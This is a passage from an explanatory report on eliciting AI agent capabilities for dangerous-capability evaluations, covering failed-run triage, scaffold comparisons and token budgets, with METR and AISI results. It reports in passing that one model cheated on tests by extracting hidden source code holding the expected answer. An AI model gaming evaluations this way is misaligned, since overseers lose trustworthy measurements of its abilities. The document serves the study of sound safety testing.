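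A real limit can also produce identical errors. A model that misunderstands one encryption method may make the same mistake in every run, and only someone who knows cryptography would notice. Failures on tasks that people found easy can mislead too, because the tasks may be harder for the agent. METR gives the example of people relying on information that the agent doesn't have.

A fixable fault and a real limit often each explain part of a failure. Once someone installs a missing package, the agent may get past the first step of an attack and then misjudge the second. The missing package explains the early failure, but the agent may still be unable to finish the attack.

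### When "not elicited well enough" is a fair explanation

A critic can excuse any low score by saying that better elicitation might have worked, because no result would count against that claim.

Poor elicitation deserves weight as an explanation for a low score when evaluators can name a fault and predict what fixing it will do. The research group Transluce used its transcript-analysis tool, Docent, on a hacking test and found that agents were trying to use software packages missing from the test environment. If the missing packages were lowering scores, installing them should raise scores, mostly on tasks where agents had tried to use them. If scores stayed the same, the evaluator could drop this explanation. Transluce added the packages, and performance rose by 10%, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

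If a fix doesn't raise the score, that is evidence only against the fault it addressed, and the critic may suggest another. But each new suggestion should point to something in the transcripts, and after several fixes have changed nothing, the evaluator has reason to expect less from the next. B4's refusals in the AISI study are a specific fault with an untested fix, so they are a good reason to withhold judgement about B4, but not to assume that it would have scored well without them.

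When fixable faults keep turning up, a critic can reasonably suspect that a model has more hidden ability, even without naming the next fault. In its 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, METR found that the models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

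Someone who attributes a failure to a real limit should also predict that such failures will survive sensible fixes and become more common as tasks get harder. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. It doesn't ask them to prove that no improvement exists, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score.

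### Sorting 40 failed runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent scores below 50% on a set of 20 hacking tasks. The agent makes three attempts at each, passes 20 of the 60 runs and fails 40, for a score of 33%. The evaluator reads the 40 failed runs and sorts them:

- 14 are spurious. In eight, the agent needed a missing package, and in six it refused.
- 10 are tradeoffs. The agent rechecked every step until it ran out of tokens.
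- 16 are real. The agent misunderstood how the target program handles memory, in a variety of ways.

The evaluator installs the package, switches to a version of the model that refuses less, and reruns the 14 spurious failures. Eight now pass, and the other six fail because of reasoning errors. The agent now has 28 passes, or 47%, still below the threshold.

The conclusion now depends on how the evaluator handles the ten tradeoffs. If the evaluator tells the agent to check less on those tasks and seven of the reruns pass, the score rises to 58%. If the evaluator still counts those tasks as failures, because the same instruction caused careless mistakes on the development tasks, the score stays at 47%.

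| Treatment of the failed runs | Passes out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all as failures | 20 | 33% |
| Fix and rerun spurious failures | 28 | 47% |
| Fix and rerun spurious failures and tradeoffs | 35 | 58% |
| Count every spurious failure and tradeoff as a success | 44 | 73% |

Which score to use depends on the inability claim. An attacker with a single target can adjust the agent to suit it, so 58% is the better guide to misuse. If the claim concerns an agent that must handle any task without such adjustments, 47% is more relevant. The evaluator should choose during development, because anyone who chooses after seeing both scores can pick the one that falls on the side of the threshold they prefer.

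Rerunning only the failures also biases the score upwards. If a model has a one-in-three chance of passing each attempt, about five of the 14 failed runs will pass the second time even if nothing has been fixed. The evaluator can separate luck from the effect of the fix by rerunning all 60 attempts in the repaired set-up, or by rerunning the 14 failures without the repair as a comparison.

METR acknowledged a similar bias in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After reading many failed runs by hand, it identified seven tasks as problematic. Excluding them raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures. The change was small compared with the original estimate's uncertainty range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours, and did not affect METR's view of the risk.

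Disputed passes can change a result much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

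## Testing whether prompts, tools and scaffolds change the result

Reading failed runs gives evaluators ideas about what is holding a model back. They can test an idea by changing the prompt, a tool or the scaffold and checking whether the score rises by more than chance would explain. The size of the effect varies widely across published results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which one model's score differed by nearly 48 percentage points between scaffolds. METR, however, found no measurable difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones built for programmers.

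### Running a fair comparison

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides the work of a scaffold, or "harness", into choosing what the model sees at each step, carrying out the model's actions and deciding when the run ends. When the researchers swap scaffolds, they keep the tasks, the exact version of the model, the software that runs it, the amount of text it can take in at once, the time limit and the random seeds the same. Any extra calls a scaffold makes to the model, for instance to summarise earlier steps, count towards the same budget.

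The exact model version matters because different versions can share a name. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, months apart. Someone who compares two published scores for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" may be comparing two models as well as two scaffolds.

Changing one thing at a time shows which change raised the score. But a claim that a model can't do a task depends more on how high the score can go, so the evaluator should also test the most promising changes together. Some changes only work in combination. For example, a prompt that tells an agent to run a program's tests doesn't help unless the agent has a tool for running them.

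The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist that the institute's teams use for these experiments. It covers experimental design, sharing results, and how to build prompts and scaffolds. Such an experiment might use 200 hacking tasks to test whether a scaffold with a separate planning step beats the current one.

The design part of the checklist starts with a suitable baseline, which here is the current scaffold. Its advice on craft includes finding and fixing "egregious failures", and the evaluator should do this to the baseline before comparing the two scaffolds. Otherwise the new scaffold may get credit for a gain that a one-line fix to the old one would also have produced.

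Next, before collecting results, the evaluator chooses how to analyze them, such as by comparing pass rates on the same tasks. The evaluator then runs a pilot study on a few tasks to catch faults while they are still easy to fix.

Under the checklist, researchers check during tuning that the agent uses outside tools properly, and they try the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The AI Security Institute also lists generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Some of these techniques need more computing power or skill than a given attacker has. The evaluator should also spend similar effort tuning both scaffolds, because if one gets a month of work and the other an afternoon, the comparison mostly measures the difference in effort.

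One item on the checklist is to avoid *data leakage*, which happens when information about the test tasks reaches the agent or the person tuning it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the official example-based agent for τ-Bench, the customer-service test, loads demonstrations that overlap with the test set. A high score for that scaffold could therefore come from the agent having seen the answers.

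To prevent leakage, the evaluator splits the tasks before starting. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, draws on the AISI protocol. It suggests three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Tests of agents are formally outside its scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them. In the example, the evaluator might explore with 4 tasks, tune on 140 and keep 56 for the final comparison. The network also asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

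Suppose the old scaffold solves 17 of the 56 held-out tasks (30%) and the new one solves 23 (41%), including nine that the old one failed, but fails three that the old one solved. The gain is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +23, so the planning step could be useless or could add 20 points. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many tasks. The suggested 20–30% is a rule of thumb, and it can leave too few tasks for the final score when the whole set is small.

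Small task sets are common. *The Double Measurement Confound* includes a test of three models, each with four scaffolds, on 15 τ-Bench tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 20 to 27 points, but 27 points is only four tasks. GPT-4o's best scaffold solved six tasks that its worst one failed, and failed two that the worst one solved. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time. All three models did worst with the same scaffold, which is better evidence that the scaffold affects scores than any single gap is. However, a quirk in those 15 tasks could have affected all three models.

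Repeating each task reduces the effect of randomness in a model's output, some of which remains even at settings meant to remove it. But repetition can't make up for having too few tasks. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own items from its *generalised accuracy*, which is its accuracy on the wider range of tasks those items represent. Running 56 hacking tasks ten times each produces a precise estimate of accuracy on those 56, but leaves a lot of uncertainty about how the model would do on other hacking tasks.

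Under the protocol, researchers report failed attempts at elicitation as well as successful ones, which spares colleagues from repeating the failures. It also helps readers judge the claim. If an evaluator tried 20 scaffolds and reports only the best, part of its apparent gain is probably luck. And when none of the 20 helped and the evaluator leaves them all out, readers can't tell how thoroughly it tried to raise the score.

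### METR's GPT-4 experiment

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured how much OpenAI's *post-training* had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and how much further METR could improve it. Post-training follows a model's initial training on text and teaches it to follow instructions, among other things.

METR built a series of six GPT-4 agents. The first three used the same basic scaffold, which could run commands and Python code, with three versions of GPT-4: the base model before post-training, the initial release, and the June 2023 update. The other three kept the June version and improved what surrounded it:

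1. METR switched to OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools.
2. It added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images, and revised the prompts.
3. It had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a *reward model* rated highest. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families, including building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one and answering hard science questions with web access. METR had not used these tasks while developing the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and performance had levelled off by the time agents reached it.

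With the same basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June version on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent produced a gain of about the same size. METR's own improvements raised the score further, to 38%, but not by a statistically significant amount. The 30% and 38% scores each had an uncertainty of six points either way. Treating them as independent gives a range of about zero to 16 points for the gain from METR's improvements.

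METR also ran two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, which is a simple loop of actions and results. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. This was true even though METR had improved ReAct's handling of long outputs, without which it performed very poorly. An evaluator who used either agent off the shelf would have underestimated GPT-4's capabilities.

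METR gives reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks on which it expected these agents to perform differently, and kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks. A broader set might have shown smaller differences. METR also spent only a day or two prompting the base model, and a better prompt would have raised the 5% and reduced the apparent effect of post-training.

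Other factors could have made the estimates too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI may have done less to improve GPT-4 at those, leaving more room for easy gains. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, without direct access to the weights. It also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

METR concluded that evaluators should test models that have already been competently trained as agents. It also tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get from such models, though it still expected "substantial headroom to remain". Weights and training methods have changed completely since GPT-4, so the experiment is now mainly useful as an example of how to divide a gain between the developer's training and the evaluator's work.

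### Claude Code and Codex

METR measures time horizons mostly with its own scaffolds, and some readers suspected that this made the results too low. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised each for their own models. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using OpenAI's GPT-5. Triframe is METR's more complex scaffold. Before every action, the model gives itself advice, proposes several actions in parallel and rates them, and the scaffold carries out the highest rated.

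METR used a *bootstrap* to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. This method redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether its own mistakes explained the result. It read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse, and corrected the scores where its scoring code had rejected right answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. This check tended to favour Claude Code and Codex, because METR looked for such faults only where they had done badly, but they still didn't do better overall. METR also worried that Claude Code needed more than its 8 million tokens per task, so it ran the test again with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

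People usually check in on Codex and Claude Code during a task, whereas METR's tasks run without human input. Some of the agents' behavior in the transcripts seems poorly suited to working alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. In one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had a limited number of queries and used most of them through an automated script without printing the results.

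METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. Its preliminary measurements suggested that these were the better of its own two scaffolds for each model.

METR thought that prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might moderately improve their performance. It also did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had made for Codex. METR doubted that using this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a 50% increase could matter to someone who must show that a model stays below a threshold.

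### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Other recent models have shown large gaps between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second gave the model three roles, with a planner that divided up the work, an actor that did it and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Starace published his predictions before collecting data and ran each of 139 questions three times, though some runs did not finish.

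A software fault between the test program and Anthropic's servers spoiled many runs, mostly those using the two scaffolds that included planning. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. The last column includes the spoiled runs as wrong answers, and the other columns exclude them.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, spoiled runs counted as wrong |
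|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 is the difference between 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Counting the spoiled runs as wrong halves the gap, but it also penalizes the scaffolds for a fault in other software. Leaving those runs out may inflate the scaffolds' scores if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions. The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance. Each gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and random variation would produce a small gap even between three equally good scaffolds.

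Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the most capable model had the largest gap between scaffolds. The best scaffold also depended on the model. Writing a full plan first gave Gemini its best result on the harder questions, 86%. With the same scaffold, Haiku scored 23% on the easier questions, far below its other scores.

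Two features of the experiment make the gaps harder to interpret. ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so comparisons with it mix the effect of planning with the effect of different tools. Starace also turned off reasoning mode for every model to control costs. A model that cannot reason at length before acting may gain more from a scaffold that makes it plan, and someone using these models for real work would probably have reasoning on.

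The planning scaffolds outperformed ReAct while doing less work. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater, and six for the scaffold that planned everything first. ReAct also wrote more text.

### Why some gaps are large and others are close to zero

How much a better scaffold raises a score depends partly on how weak the baseline was. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model fixed around 33% with their deliberately simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

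This 29-point gap shows how much a low-effort test could miss, but not which change raised the score. The best scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or more inference compute, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues also compared a baseline they knew to be low with the highest score on a long-running public leaderboard to which many teams had submitted agents.

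How much a scaffold changes the score also depends on the model's post-training. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gathers published SWE-bench Verified scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The much newer Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far more elaborate system. A plausible reason for the smaller gap is that developers now train models to do things that older scaffolds had to make them do, such as testing a fix before submitting it.

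The gap between simple set-ups and the best ones narrowed more than forecast, because the simple ones improved much faster than predicted and the best ones fell short. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 agents with little elicitation would reach 54% on this benchmark and the best agents 87%, a gap of 33 points. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% with a minimal scaffold, only about four points below the 80.9% that Anthropic reported.

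Opus 4.7's results on GAIA suggest that better post-training does not always remove the gap between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, both much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators therefore still need to compare scaffolds when they test recent models.

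The choice of tasks also limits what a comparison can show. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all of GAIA's harder document questions correctly with ReAct, so a planning step could not have raised their scores there. If tasks are so hard that a model scores zero with both scaffolds, the comparison cannot show a difference between them either. The evaluator needs tasks that the baseline sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

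A small gap between low- and high-elicitation scores can also mean that few people have worked on elicitation for that benchmark. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. They thought the gap was smaller than for SWE-bench Verified because far less effort had gone into eliciting performance on Cybench. This is a problem for safety testing because dangerous tasks tend to attract less public competition than bug fixing, so the best public agent may be much weaker than one a determined attacker could build.

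### What a null result shows

In METR's comparison, Claude Code and Codex, as METR set them up, did not measurably raise the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This does not rule out that an untested scaffold would.

A null result is more informative when the confidence interval is narrow. In the example with 56 held-out tasks, the gain was not statistically significant, but an evaluator who reported "no effect" would be hiding a possible improvement of 23 points. An improvement that large would lift the score from 30% to 53%, past a 50% threshold. If 1,000 tasks had narrowed the interval to between −2 and +3 points, the evaluator could conclude that this planning step makes little difference.

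An evaluator learns more from several null results if the scaffolds differ from one another. METR had also tried Claude Code or Codex with three other models since April 2025 and had seen no major improvements, so it is less likely to be missing a large gain from these products. But Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, so its failure to help is weak evidence about scaffolds that work in a completely different way.

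The evaluator should also check that the comparison could have detected a gain, for example by running the new scaffold on tasks where other teams have shown that it helps. If the known improvement doesn't appear, the evaluator has probably set up the scaffold incorrectly, and its failure to raise scores on the dangerous tasks means very little.

For prompts, researchers have begun to estimate how much improvement remains undiscovered. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, break prompts into short instructions that each reliably change a model's results. They collect these from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts that another optimisation program has produced. They then borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every animal caught today was also caught yesterday, few are left to find. With *S*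 different instructions found so far, of which *f*₁ turned up once and *f*₂ turned up twice, the estimated total is:

*N* = *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

Suppose a search has found 40 instructions, 12 of them once and 10 twice. The formula gives 40 + (12 × 11) / (2 × 11) = 46, so about six have not been found. The estimate tends to be too low. Spangher and colleagues then plot how much each new instruction has added to the score and extend the curve to cover the missing ones. When they checked these predictions partway through a search, the error was about 5%.

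With this method, an evaluator can estimate what further searching would add instead of reporting only that they tried many prompts. The estimate covers only what the same search would eventually find. Spangher and colleagues note that their method leaves out changes that don't break down into separate instructions, such as the prompt's tone or the character it asks the model to play. One instruction with an unusually large effect could also make the extrapolation wrong. The method doesn't cover new tools or scaffolds either. For those, an evaluator still has to rely on how many different designs people have tried and how hard they worked on them.

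## Testing whether a larger compute budget changes the result

METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have added little to their scores. Many newer models continue to solve tasks past 10 million tokens. If the evaluator stops such a model early, its unfinished attempts count as failures. The evaluator can measure this effect by rerunning the same tasks with a much larger budget.

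### Longer attempts and more attempts

Extra compute can lengthen a single attempt (*serial* compute) or run several attempts that each start from scratch (*parallel* compute). A longer attempt lets the agent explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. With parallel compute, if an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But someone then has to pick out the attempt that worked, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for medical advice.

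Long runs need support from the scaffold. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, such as 200,000 tokens, and it rereads the history of the run at every step. *Context compaction* replaces the older part of that history with the model's own summary, so the run can continue for millions of tokens. *Resubmission* lets the agent submit a new answer after its first. Without it, the run ends at the first answer and the rest of the budget goes unused.

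### AISI's tests with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at AISI that used large compute budgets, compaction and resubmission. The six models tested were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran in the same simple ReAct loop on five benchmarks. The paper also includes existing AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, one of ten models on short exercises and one of five models on a long simulated attack called The Last Ones.

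| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Health questions, scored on doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
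| Cyber exercises | Short hacking exercises with a hidden flag | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated network attack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback and five without. In the runs without feedback, the scaffold responded to every submission with "Your answer has been saved". In the runs with feedback, the scaffold reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. A model could submit up to 999 times. To stop the model from repeatedly submitting the same answer, a second model ended the run after at least three submissions in a row that meant the same thing.

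The cyber runs all included feedback on whether the model had finished the task.

### Measuring whether a score is still rising

McFadyen and colleagues plot the score against the number of tokens used. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the best score that the run ever reached, and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached it. The run's score at a budget of *t* tokens is then:

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

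The success curve *y*(*t*) is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs. Suppose a model attempts a task four times. It solves the task after 0.8 million tokens in the first run, 3 million in the second and 9 million in the third, and never solves it in the fourth. Its score is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million.

To judge whether a curve is still rising at the token limit, or *cap*, the researchers measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

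*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The unit of *g* is percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 39% at 5 million tokens and 42% at its cap of 10 million, *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10. If the curve kept that slope, the model would reach 52% at 100 million tokens and pass a 50% threshold that it missed in the test.

McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when *g* is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. Very few runs can determine whether a curve falls below that threshold. On a benchmark with 500 runs (100 tasks, five runs each), one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and leaves the curve "flat", while two add 0.4 and make it "rising". FrontierMath has only 60 runs per model in each feedback condition, so a single late success is enough to make the curve "rising". An evaluator who reports the slope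 should therefore also report how many runs succeeded late.

Reading the results for every smaller budget off one long run saves compute, but it can mislead. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, just as a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. An agent that knew it had 2 million tokens might skip some checks and finish in time. The curve from the long run would then understate what the model can do on a small budget and exaggerate the gain from a large one. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how their work will be scored, although it doesn't know how large the effect is.

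### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own token limits with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically use. Published tests of TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or turns instead of tokens, so they used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would have used when it reached those limits. Where the usual budgets varied, they measured the gain from the highest one. The last column shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the budget increase.

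| Benchmark | Top of usual range | Limit in the study | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

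TerminalBench gained only about one point because the researchers raised its budget by little more than a third. Its score was rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. By contrast, the HealthBench score barely moved although its budget grew several hundredfold. (The real increase was somewhat smaller for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, because their usual limits count only the tokens a model writes.) Gains also varied widely between models, with a spread of more than ten points either side of the average on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

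AISI's July post reported a much larger increase for software, about 25% across TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The two results are compatible because AISI measured the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues start at 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement happens within the range of usual budgets, so a test misses little of it near the top of that range but a good deal near the bottom.

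AISI's July percentages are also probably relative increases, not percentage points. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points to an average of about 62% is a relative increase of 23%, which is close to AISI's figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions.

Cyber scores kept rising the longest. All ten models were still improving on the short exercises at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low score, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

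A compute budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, so an evaluator who tests each new model at the same small budget can miss a growing share of what it can do. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's *reach* if the model solves it in at least two runs. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks where the researchers could measure it, and the additional tasks they solved were often the harder ones. Newer models were also more reliable on most benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving.

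### When the curve is flat

If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the compute limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A score that stops improving with more compute is better evidence of inability, but the way the evaluator ran the test can also cause this plateau.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but this isn't necessarily a real limit. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept repeating itself, and none used up its budget of 10 million tokens. The same was true of 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. These results show that a larger budget doesn't help a model that has settled on an answer, but they leave open what the model would achieve with a scaffold that made it spend the tokens on new approaches.

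The researchers then used the same data to estimate how success rates would have changed if they had split each budget across ten separate runs and counted a success in any of them. At the full budget, the average success rate on HealthBench (counting a score of at least 0.38 as a success) rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%, and on TerminalBench from 66% to 72%. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained only three percentage points each. An evaluator who had tried only longer runs would have wrongly concluded that more compute doesn't raise HealthBench scores.

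Grading errors may account for part of that HealthBench gain. The language model that graded the answers scored 17% of a checked sample at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true in an average but not when only the best of ten runs counts, because one answer graded too high is enough for a pass. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the grader there wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers in the sample.

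More attempts help only if each has enough tokens to make progress on the task. Splitting the tokens across ten runs gave better results than using them all in one run once the total reached about 23,000 on HealthBench, but on SWE-Bench Pro this took at least 23 million. Newer models gained less from separate runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The evaluator has to try both approaches, since neither is best for every task.

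There is also evidence for real plateaus. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, finds that each extra token adds less and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. AISI's cyber results also show each token adding less, since each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, but the scores had not stopped rising. METR found in a preliminary result that Claude Code barely improved with four times the tokens, which is closer to MIRI's finding.

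### What being told the answer is right adds

Feedback on whether answers are correct can push a score above what a real user would get, since someone with a question that nobody has answered has no answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised the success rate by 25 points when the scaffold gave the model this feedback and by 9 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options, but feedback that an answer is wrong still helps a model rule it out.

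The effect of feedback depends on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded. Models could realistically get feedback in some kinds of work, since a programmer can run tests and a mathematician can put a formal proof through a checker.

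Scoring was generous even in the runs without feedback, because a task counted as solved if *any* submission was right, even one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

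The scoring rule should depend on the claim. To predict what a customer will get, the evaluator should score the answer the customer would receive. To claim that a model can't do a task, generous scoring is safer, because a model that stays below the threshold even when it is told which answers are right is unlikely to do better without that help.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

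Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber exercises. Tokens grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked the trend only for software and cyber tasks.

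The Last Ones gives a rough sense of scale. Its minimum of 30 million tokens for about 20 hours of expert work comes to 1.5 million tokens per hour. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out on tasks longer than an hour and 40 minutes, however good the model is, while 50 million lasts for about 33 hours. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. That increase is steeper than its own fitted trend allows, since under the trend a 40-hour week would need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

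A tight token budget is easy to mistake for a limit on the agent's capability, because in both cases the agent passes short tasks and fails more often as tasks get longer. Transcripts can help distinguish the two, because an under-budgeted run stops at the token limit while the agent is still making progress.

Time horizons are very sensitive to the compute budget. On AISI's cyber exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend among models from the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget, compared with 67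 to 91 days with the smaller one.

This matters for any inability claim with an end date. Horizons grow about fivefold in six months if they double every 79 days, and about sixteenfold if they double every 45 days. If a developer bases a safety margin on the slower trend but the faster one holds, the margin could run out in about half the expected time.

Some evaluators have a good reason to keep the budget low. METR quotes an AISI post explaining that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate a time horizon. A low limit spreads out the scores, which makes models easier to rank, but the resulting scores are a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do something.

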